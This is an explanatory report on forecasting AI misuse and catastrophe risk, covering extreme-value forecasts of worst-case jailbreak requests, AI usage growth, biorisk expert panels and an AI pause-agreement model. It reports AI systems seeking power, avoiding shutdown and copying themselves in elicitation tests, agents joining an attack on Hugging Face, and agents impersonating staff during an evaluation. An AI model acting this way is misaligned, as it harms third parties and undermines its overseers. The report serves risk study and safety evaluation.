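A few unusually effective requests often account for much of this risk. The forecaster therefore needs to know how effective the worst requests become as more of them arrive. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. A test of 1,000 requests gives a rough value for Q(1,000), but Q(1,000,000) has to come from extrapolation, which takes four steps:

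1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test request.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
4. Extend the line to rarer requests, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the Gumbel distribution, for which the line in step 3 becomes straight at high scores. The double logarithm also guarantees that the converted forecast is always a valid probability, however far the line extends. In terms of Q, the result is a power law:

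−log Q(n) = K · n^(−c),

where K and c come from the fitted line.

Suppose that one test request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The power law implies that it will fall by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in requests.

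| Requests (n) | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n) | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The worst request in the test would produce harm about once in 10,000 tries, while the worst of a million requests would do so about once in 15 tries.

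### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 requests per substance, then measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. Most forecasts used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to predict what would happen with 10,000 to 90,000. For the chance of at least one harmful output, the researchers went up to 500,000 requests by drawing repeatedly from the same set.

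They compared the method with a simpler baseline, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores and estimated the extremes from it. The table gives their average logarithmic errors as factors, so an error of 10x means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 50x | 250x |
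| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability | 6x to 7x | 2,000x to 11,000x |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 20x | 330x |

The baseline did worse because typical requests are a poor guide to the most effective ones. Its forecasts for the worst request were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

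An error of 50x is still large. The extreme-value forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, which implies that the other 28% were off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Larger tests improved the forecasts, and 86% were within a factor of ten with 900 test requests and 90,000 to predict.

Most of these measurements used the probability of one exact answer, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked whether they contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. Neither method measures how much harm a person could do with the answers, which forecasters often ask expert panels to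 estimate.

The method also worked for failures that users had not tried to cause. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When no prompt in the test had made the model favour the harmful choice, forecasts of how often other prompts would do so were off by a factor of about 11, compared with 13,000 for the baseline. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what it does as an agent with real tools.

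No experiment predicted more than three orders of magnitude beyond its test set. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of requests with only slightly more extrapolation, which is optimistic because going from 1,000 to a billion covers six orders of magnitude. The error in the predicted chance of at least one harmful output did grow slowly, from 14x at 10,000 requests to 23x at 500,000. But each forecast depends on ten test requests, and a small test may not include any of the kinds of request that matter most when a model receives a billion.

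### How fast use is growing

Even a perfect curve for Q(n) gives the wrong risk if the estimate of n, the number of requests, is wrong. Nobody publishes a full count of the requests that AI systems answer, and the available measures have grown at very different rates.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of ChatGPT | November 2023 to October 2025 | 3x |
| Tokens processed by Google | May 2024 to May 2025 | 50x |
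| Tokens processed by Google | May 2025 to May 2026 | 7x |
| Peak computing capacity of all AI chips sold | Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 2.6x |
| Capacity of the same chips to run AI agents | Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 4.6x |

OpenAI announced 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025. The total grew close to 3x a year throughout, but at that rate it would exceed the world's population in a little over two more years.

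Growth rates in AI use can change quickly. In *Industrialising Intelligence*, Heffernan cites Google's monthly totals of 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024, over 480 trillion a year later and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. A forecaster who extended the first year's growth rate would have predicted about 24 quadrillion for May 2026, more than seven times the actual total.

Some uses are growing faster still. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month. At that pace, the value would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the growth rate will have to fall.

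Demand can also exceed what the chips can supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly 10x a year, while the capacity to produce them with a fixed-size model grows 3.4x. Use could grow faster than 3.4x a year if providers switched to smaller or more efficient models. Otherwise, prices would rise and some requests would go unanswered.

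### Why capacity for agents grew faster than compute

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for a chip's memory and its communication with other chips as well as its arithmetic speed. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the index, each request in the standard workload has 262,000 tokens of context already processed and stored, plus about 1,000 new tokens.

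The stored context is what makes memory so important. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read back stored data about all the earlier text. Epoch AI's study of the compute crunch approximates the time for each stage of the work as

time = max(time for arithmetic, time for moving data).

While the model is writing, moving data usually takes longer than doing the arithmetic, so a chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would help little. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis adds that agents reuse so much earlier text that a provider also has to move stored data efficiently between machines.

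Newer chips improved most in these respects. On the index, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, a much larger gain than in peak 8-bit arithmetic. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips, which include the GB300, supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents but only 50% of its peak computing power.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with estimates of chip sales and found that inference capacity had grown 4.6x, compared with 2.6x for 8-bit compute. Uncertainty about the number and mix of chips gives a 90% range of 4.2x to 5.1x. The index leaves out software quality, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the calculated throughput. That error would not change the growth estimate if older chips fell short by the same proportion.

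The total stock of computing capacity for agents is unlikely to keep growing 4.6x a year. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and Nvidia's next platform should improve on the GB300 by only about 2.2x.

### From growth in use to risk

Suppose a developer expects 0.3 harmful events a month at today's level of use. The chance of at least one in a given month is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. If use grows 2.6x, the expected number rises to 0.78 and the chance to 54%. If use grows 4.6x, the expected number rises to 1.38 and the chance to 75%.

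| Growth in use | Monthly chance today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 2.6x a year | 26% | 54% | 87% |
| 4.6x a year | 26% | 75% | 99.8% |

A forecaster who used compute capacity to estimate use would choose the middle row, while one who used capacity for agents would choose the last. Neither figure measures use directly, because chips can be idle or busy training models, and one developer's traffic may grow much faster or slower than the world's stock of chips.

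If growth slowed from 4.6x in the first year to 3.3x in the second, the chance of at least one event in a month would still be 99% after two years, but the expected number of events a month would be 4.6 instead of 6.3. For harms a developer can repair, the expected number is therefore more informative than a probability already near 100%, while for a catastrophe the chance of even one event matters most.

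### When requests and tasks change

The calculation so far increases the number of requests but keeps their content the same. Jones and colleagues also assumed this, drawing test and deployment requests from the same source. They point out that users find new uses for models as capabilities improve, and that attackers adapt their requests to what the model does.

On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models, agents began using more tokens than people in February 2026. Since then, Heffernan reports, agents' use has grown 37x and people's use 5x. The figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter, and cover only use through that service.

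Suppose a token from an agent is ten times as likely to cause harm as a token from a person. If agents and people began with equal use, total use would have grown 21x and expected harm 34x. A forecast that applied February's average failure rate to total use would have missed more than a third of the expected harm. A better forecast would use a separate growth rate and failure rate for each group, then add the results.

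Token counts can also overstate the opportunities for harm. More than 85% of agent tokens on OpenRouter come from stored prompts, which means the agent is mostly rereading text. A tenfold increase in tokens may therefore bring far fewer than ten times as many new decisions that could go wrong.

Longer tasks do give an agent more chances to fail. If each of k steps has an independent probability q of causing harm, the chance of harm during the task is

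1 − (1 − q)^k ≈ kq,

as long as kq is small. A 200-step task is then about 20 times as risky as a 10-step task. This would overstate the risk if the agent could notice and reverse a mistake before it did any harm. It would understate the risk if one bad decision made the next more likely, or if agents received more access to sensitive systems for longer tasks.

If each step of a task sends a new request to the model, forecasters should multiply the number of completed tasks by task length, but not the number of requests, which already includes the extra steps. Longer contexts reduce how many requests the chips can serve. In Epoch AI's calculations, the same Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second when each request has 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million when it has 128,000.

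Past records cannot show how attackers will respond to a system that nobody has yet deployed. Schmitt (2026) proves a version of this point for financial market forecasts in *Algometrics*. A trading model that looks accurate on historical prices can fail once traders act on its forecasts and so change prices. Historical data alone cannot show the size of this effect, but randomised or staggered use can. AI developers could similarly release a system to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, then check whether its failure rate changes as people learn to use or attack it.

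### Improving safeguards

Developers can also lower the failure rate. The expected number of events in month t is

λ(t) = N(t) · p(t),

where N is the number of requests and p the failure rate, so their growth factors multiply. To keep λ constant while use grows 4.6x a year, a developer has to cut the failure rate by 78% every year. With growth of 2.6x, a cut of 62% is enough. If safeguards halve the failure rate in a year when use grows 4.6x, the monthly chance in the worked example rises from 26% to 50% instead of 75%.

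A safeguard that makes failures 100 times rarer offsets about three years of growth at 4.6x a year, or almost five at 2.6x. But developers often improve safeguards in response to failures they have seen. A filter that stops the common attacks but misses the most effective ones would greatly improve test results and still leave much of the risk in a large deployment.

Some evidence suggests that wider use of AI need not quickly cause widespread harm. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is mildly reassuring about common attacks, but a poll would be unlikely to detect one severe attack on a company or power grid.

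Jones and colleagues also suggest using their method after release to estimate how long a deployment can continue at low risk. Each week, a developer could recalculate the curve with recent requests and limit access if the forecast rose too high. This would replace a fixed failure rate with an up-to-date one, though a new type of attack could still cause harm before the developer had data on it.

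### Copies that fail together

All the formulas above treat failures as independent, given the failure rate. This assumption is doubtful when millions of users rely on copies of one model, because an instruction that misleads one copy will probably mislead others. Agents that can communicate may also spread a harmful plan among themselves. METR's August 2026 report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

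Financial firms have had a similar problem with algorithms that resemble one another. Schmitt cites August 2007, when many investment funds were using similar trading signals and their strategies failed at the same time. Testing each fund's strategy separately on past prices would not have revealed this risk.

Suppose failures arrive in clusters with an average size of m, and the clusters themselves are independent. If λ is still the expected number of individual failures, the chance of at least one is

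1 − e^(−λ/m).

In the worked example, growth of 4.6x gave 1.38 expected events a month. If the events come in clusters of ten, there are 0.138 clusters a month, and the chance of at least one event in a month falls from 75% to 13%. But a month with a cluster has ten events on average, and ten simultaneous attacks may do more than ten times the damage of one if they overwhelm responders.

Clustering also makes a period without events less reassuring. With an average of 1.38 independent events a month, the chance of a year without any would be about one in 16 million, so a developer who saw none could safely conclude that the estimate was too high. If the events came in clusters of ten, that chance would be about 19%.

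Developers should record which failures share a cause. Epoch AI reported three events in October 2026 in which agents probed its website and impersonated its staff, all during another organisation's alignment evaluation. Counting these as three independent failures would overstate how often such evaluations go wrong, but counting them as one would hide how many attempts a single evaluation can produce. A forecast can avoid both errors by estimating the number of groups of related failures separately from the size of each group. It can then let the size grow as developers run more copies at once.

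## Expert panels on AI progress and biological risk

Nobody can test how often AI will help someone start an epidemic, even though developers can test how often their models give harmful answers. Forecasters instead ask each member of a panel for a probability and take the median. Panellists have to make assumptions about compute, efficiency and deployment to reach an answer, but they usually don't write them down. If the forecast turns out wrong, it is therefore hard to tell which assumption was at fault.

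The Forecasting Research Institute runs panels of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Its panels have repeatedly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. But when they predicted the results of a laboratory trial, they expected AI to help far more than it did.

### What the 2022 tournament asked

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Three of its questions were about drivers of AI progress: how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost, how cheap computing power would become, and how much less compute than AlexNet an image classifier would need. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question.

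Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the XPT forecasters' median answers with the inputs to Cotra's Biological Anchors model, using Cotra's 2022 update for the price of compute.

| Quantity | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
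| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the compute requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The tournament's questions didn't match Cotra's inputs exactly. One was about the retail price of a processor, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Hadshar also had to infer growth rates from the superforecasters' answers for different years.

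The superforecasters' rates imply that compute for the largest run would grow about 1.3x a year, far below the recent 5x. Spending that doubles every 8.4 years grows 1.09x a year, and a price of compute that halves every 4.1 years adds another 1.18x. Some of the gap may be because the superforecasters' rates are averages up to 2050, and growth may well have slowed by then.

Their starting point was also too low. At 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, $35 million buys about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is barely more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than five months after the tournament closed.

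### How the answers on drivers turned out

In 2023, Hadshar compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates. A dollar already bought more compute than Cotra or the superforecasters had expected it to buy one or two years later, and the largest training run had already cost more than the $35 million the superforecasters forecast for the end of 2024. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $480 million in total, so at least one cost more than $35 million unless the company split that money among 14 or more runs.

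Cotra's $1 billion was more than ten times Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of the cost of the most expensive run, so it could prove too high. The superforecasters came closer than she did on efficiency. Epoch AI estimated from historical data that the compute needed for image classification had halved every nine months, which is faster than either forecast.

With the superforecasters' medians as inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date for transformative AI of about 2090, forty years later than her own. The most aggressive inputs in their 90% range give about 2065 and the most conservative give a date after 2100. Slower growth in spending accounts for more of the delay than any other input.

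However, the superforecasters were more sceptical than their inputs implied. Their inputs give a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 in Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that they give 53% in a similar model by Epoch AI. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly, their median was 3.75%. They may have thought that both models underestimated the compute requirement, or that compute alone would not be enough. The median doesn't show which, or how much their answer would change if compute grew faster.

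In their written reasoning, teams that forecast low spending mostly started from the cost of current projects and applied a modest multiplier. Teams that forecast high spending started from company budgets or the cost of past megaprojects and assumed that spending would rise quickly to that level. One team noted that the largest training run should have cost at least $200 million by 2021 if OpenAI's 2018 trend had continued, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. The team was right that the trend had broken, but it wrongly concluded that costs had flattened, when they were still growing at a slower rate.

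In one team, five of the eight people who forecast the price of compute relied on outdated data, and many forecasters predicted future prices that were worse than those already available. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar gave her own estimates and was inclined to ignore the tournament's spending forecasts because the early ones already looked so wrong.

### Forecasts of test scores

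By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four on AI test results. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the average probability that each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
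| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected direct air capture plants to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, but the plants removed 0.01 million. So their errors about AI don't reflect a general reluctance to predict technical progress.

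Individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate, but the institute found only weak evidence that it beat the no-change method and no evidence that it beat the extended trend. Both methods had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Assuming no change would have done far worse for a driver that grows several-fold a year.

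The institute found almost no correlation between panellists' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so accuracy on those questions does not show whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

### The 2025 study of biological risk

For its next large study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk of such an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%.

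The panellists then estimated the same risk under 13 scenarios for what language models could do. In one, a model matched the best of five teams of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The median expert thought that if a model did this by early 2026, the risk in 2028 would be 1.5%, five times the baseline. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

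Most participants did not expect a model to match that team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had helped develop the test, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already matched the team by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

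The panel also estimated the effect of safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. Its median estimate of the risk was 1.25% without new measures and 0.4% with two measures in place. The first would have AI companies keep frontier models closed and protect them against users who try to get around their safeguards. The second would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline.

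That estimate depends on frontier models staying closed. If open models reached the same capability within about a year, as they have on several benchmarks, the screening of orders would be the only safeguard that still applied to their users.

### Separating "how dangerous if" from "how soon"

The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, an estimate of what will happen if something else happens first. The overall risk r combines it with the chance q that the condition comes true:

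r = q · r₁ + (1 − q) · r₀,

where r₁ is the risk if the capability arrives and r₀ the risk if it doesn't. A panellist who gives only r has merged a judgement about biology with a judgement about AI progress.

With the published medians of 0.3% for r and 1.5% for r₁, q can be at most 20%, because a higher value would require r₀ to be negative. Group medians don't have to be consistent with each other, as one person's answers should be, but a low q fits with most participants expecting the capability after 2030. The 0.3% baseline therefore already contained an assumption that AI would progress slowly.

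Once o3 had matched the virologists, q was 1, so anyone who trusted the panel's view of the danger could replace its risk estimate of 0.3% with 1.5% without another survey. If the institute had asked only for the risk in 2028, it could not have corrected the panel's error about timing.

Separate questions can also go to different people. Virologists are well placed to judge how much an attacker would gain from good laboratory advice, but they have no special knowledge of how fast training compute is growing or algorithms are improving.

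The conditional figure may still need correcting. Panellists imagined the test result arriving in early 2026, but a model reached it almost a year earlier, which suggests that AI will be more capable by 2028 than they assumed. The 1.5% also reflects more than the effect of better troubleshooting advice. A panellist told that a model has matched the virologists may infer that AI is progressing quickly in general, and raise the estimate for that reason too.

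### A risk that rises in the second year

Suppose the yearly risk is r₀ until a capability arrives at the start of year s, and r₁ from then on. The chance of at least one epidemic in n years is

1 − (1 − r₀)^(s−1) · (1 − r₁)^(n−s+1).

If the annual risk stays at 0.3% for five years, the cumulative chance is 1.5%. If the annual risk rises to 1.5% in the second year and stays there, the cumulative chance is 6.1%, about four times as high. The table also shows the results for a later rise and for the influenza scenario. The panel gave estimates only for 2028, so holding them constant over several years is an illustrative assumption.

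| Yearly risk | Chance over five years |
|---|---|
| 0.3% throughout | 1.5% |
| 0.3%, then 1.5% from year 5 | 2.7% |
| 0.3%, then 1.5% from year 2 | 6.1% |
| 0.3%, then 1.25% from year 2 (influenza scenario) | 5.2% |
| The same, with safeguards that cut the risk to 0.4% from year 4 | 3.6% |
| The same, with safeguards from year 2 | 1.9% |

Someone who accepted the 1.5% figure but expected the capability after five years would have put the total at 1.5%, even with a correct estimate of the danger. The timing of the safeguards also matters, because introducing them two years after the capability loses about half of their benefit.

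### The laboratory trial with novices

Troubleshooting questions test knowledge, but making a virus also takes practical skill. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) criticized research on AI and biological risk as early-stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency.

The organisation Active Site has since run a randomised trial. It gave 153 novices eight weeks, the necessary materials and minimal instructions for laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

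Only 5.2% of the group with language models (about four people) completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them (about five people). The difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It would probably have detected a fivefold improvement, which would have meant about 25 successes in the group with language models.

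Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the result.

| Group | Predicted success without language models | Predicted success with them |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, although the groups were small and the differences between them are uncertain. Most respondents overestimated both what novices could do alone and how much AI would help them.

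The trial weakens the case for raising the risk estimate straight from 0.3% to 1.5% because a model has passed a test. o3 matched the virologists in April 2025, but a few months later novices with language models did no better in the laboratory than novices without them. An attacker might have some training, more time or several helpers, however, and the trial provides little evidence about how much AI would help such a person. It also provides no direct evidence about the models of 2026.

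The respondents treated the result as modest evidence. Of the 65 who answered a second survey after seeing it, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey counted any human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of the 2025 study.

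Parry and colleagues also asked what a repeat of the trial with newer models would imply. The median risk would be 0.7% if 25% of the group with language models and 5% of the other group succeeded, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. A fivefold gain in laboratory success would only about double the risk, presumably because an attacker has to overcome other obstacles too. The respondents expected the success rate with language models to be 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial, so they again assumed slow progress.

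This is the institute's best reply to the complaint that tests don't measure real ability. The institute has tied a risk estimate to a repeatable experiment, and repeating the experiment would show how much the estimate should change.

### Vague conditions and anchoring on the present

A conditional forecast is useful only if people can tell whether the condition has come true. The virology condition specifies a test and a team to beat, and the institute could check it within months. The influenza condition is much harder to check because it would require a long experiment with non-experts, and the result would depend on their training, time and equipment.

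Forecasts about general AI depend even more on the definition. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. They gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, defined by cheap substitutes for human labour or a comparably profound transformation, and a 3.75% chance that AI would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year by then. They also gave a 3% chance of such growth from any cause by 2100, which is lower than the chance they gave of AI causing it by 2070.

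Anchoring on the present is harder to fix, because panellists may not notice they are doing it. The institute's main response is a standing panel called LEAP, which it now surveys repeatedly about AI progress so that forecasts can change as the drivers change.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. AGI here means AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

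The date of 2050 is therefore also a conditional forecast, and it is easy to misread. If the chance of arrival before 2100 is 80%, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is only about 40%. The expert median would be later without the condition that arrival happens before 2100.

In another 2026 report on LEAP, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, even with repeated surveys. This is a reason to expect anything that depends on test scores to happen earlier than the panel forecasts. It is a weaker reason to raise estimates of harm by the same proportion, because in the novice trial experts overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory.

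A panel could deal with anchoring more directly by asking for forecasts under different assumptions about the drivers. The institute could ask when panellists expect AGI if training compute grows 2x a year until 2030, and again if it grows 5x. Panellists who gave the same date both times would show that they did not think compute mattered much. If the two dates were far apart, readers could track actual compute growth and adjust their estimate between them, much as the result from o3 let them move from 0.3% towards 1.5%.

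## Catastrophe risk when compute grows during a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates a probability of catastrophe from explicit equations for compute, capability and safety research, whereas expert panels leave their assumptions about AI progress unstated. He uses the equations to study an agreement in which the leading AI power and its closest follower both stop developing more capable models.

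Capability stands still during such a pause, but both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's main example, a follower that secretly broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but less than six months if it waited two years to cheat. After 18.9 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

### Compute, capability and safety

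The model covers a takeoff period that begins with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over this period. Installed compute K doubles every six months:

K(t) = K(0) · 2^(t/6), with t in months.

The developer divides K among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Capability then rises at the rate

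dF/dt = φ(F) · √(x · K),

where x is the share of compute that goes to capability research. The factor φ(F) is the productivity of that research, which grows tenfold over the takeoff period because better AI helps more with the work. The square root means that four times the compute only doubles the pace of research. Research capacity, √(x · K), therefore doubles once a year. At full speed the whole takeoff takes 18 months, but the second half of the climb takes only about three.

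Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, which lowers the hazard λ:

λ = (h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt) · e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger of having a system with capability F in use. It accrues every month, even if nobody develops anything new. The second term is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It accrues only while capability rises. A year of safety research at the full-speed share adds 1.03 units to S, which cuts both hazards by 64% at every later level of capability.

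### From monthly hazard to a probability

To get the probability of catastrophe, Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period and puts the total H into

P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of H = 0.12, or about an 11% probability of catastrophe. Without a pause, the leader's takeoff has H = 1.39, or a 75% probability. Three-quarters of that cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, when the monthly hazard averages about 0.35, 15 times its average over the previous 15 months.

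Suppose the leader pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff period and continues safety research at its usual pace. Capability is still low and the step hazard is zero, so the pause itself adds only about 0.02 to H. The extra knowledge reduces the hazard of the later climb from 1.39 to 0.49. H therefore totals 0.51, which gives a 40% probability of catastrophe.

In that calculation, compute and capability both stop growing during the pause. Gan uses it only to set the rate of safety learning, which he chooses so that the result is 40%. In his other calculations, compute keeps growing during the pause.

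### What happens after the restart

The table follows from Gan's equations for a leader that pauses at the start of the takeoff period and then returns to full speed.

| Length of pause | Compute at restart | Time from restart to the end of takeoff | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 4x | 11.2 months | 5 months |
| 24 months | 16x | 6.5 months | 13 months |
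| 36 months | 64x | 3.6 months | 22 months |

A one-year pause delays the end of takeoff by only five months if compute keeps growing. A forecaster who assumed that the pause stopped every driver of AI progress would predict a one-year delay.

A pause can still lower the risk a great deal, because developers can use the time and the idle compute for safety research. If both countries race, the model gives a global catastrophe probability of 80%. A 12-month joint pause lowers it to 27%, a 24-month pause to 7% and a 36-month pause to 2.3%. These figures assume that the first country to complete its takeoff can end the danger from the other. If the follower also runs its takeoff to completion, a 24-month pause leaves the probability at 79%.

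### The follower's catch-up time

The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader:

dF_B/dt = own research + δ · (F − F_B).

F_B is the follower's capability, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6%. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but this share shrinks as the gap closes. The follower closes the last part of the gap mostly through its own research, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, even though it is only six months behind.

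If both countries comply, the gap and the strength of diffusion stay the same. But a follower that starts cheating after two years has 16 times the compute and four times the research capacity it had at the beginning. Its catch-up time has fallen by about half, to 5.74 months.

### Why the agreement fails after 18.9 months

Gan gives each government a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0.

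Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect a secret programme, and w the number of months in which the other country can still respond. The chance of detection in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

e^(−mw) · (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which means that m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and the agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months.

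| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (m) | Within the limit of 0.0556? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9. If the pause also stopped compute growth, the catch-up time would not shrink and the agreement would not expire for this reason. The capability gap is as wide at month 24 as on the first day, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the change. Inspectors who need ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start, but after a year the follower could catch up before they noticed.

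Deterrence is also weak in this example. At the lowest level of monitoring that makes cheating unprofitable, a cheater still has a 68% chance of catching up undetected. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would require an m of about 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for.

### Which inputs decide the date

Gan took the 75% probability of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and scaled the hazard to match, so the model provides no evidence that the true figure is near 75%.

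The 18.9-month result instead uses the agreement calculation's own risks of catastrophe, which are 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. When Gan substitutes risks from the 75% scenario, racing is so dangerous that the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. Its threat to restart becomes credible only once safety research makes racing less dangerous, and the agreement can be supported only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If he scales the scenario to 25% instead, each country gains less from avoiding a race, and the agreement lasts a few days.

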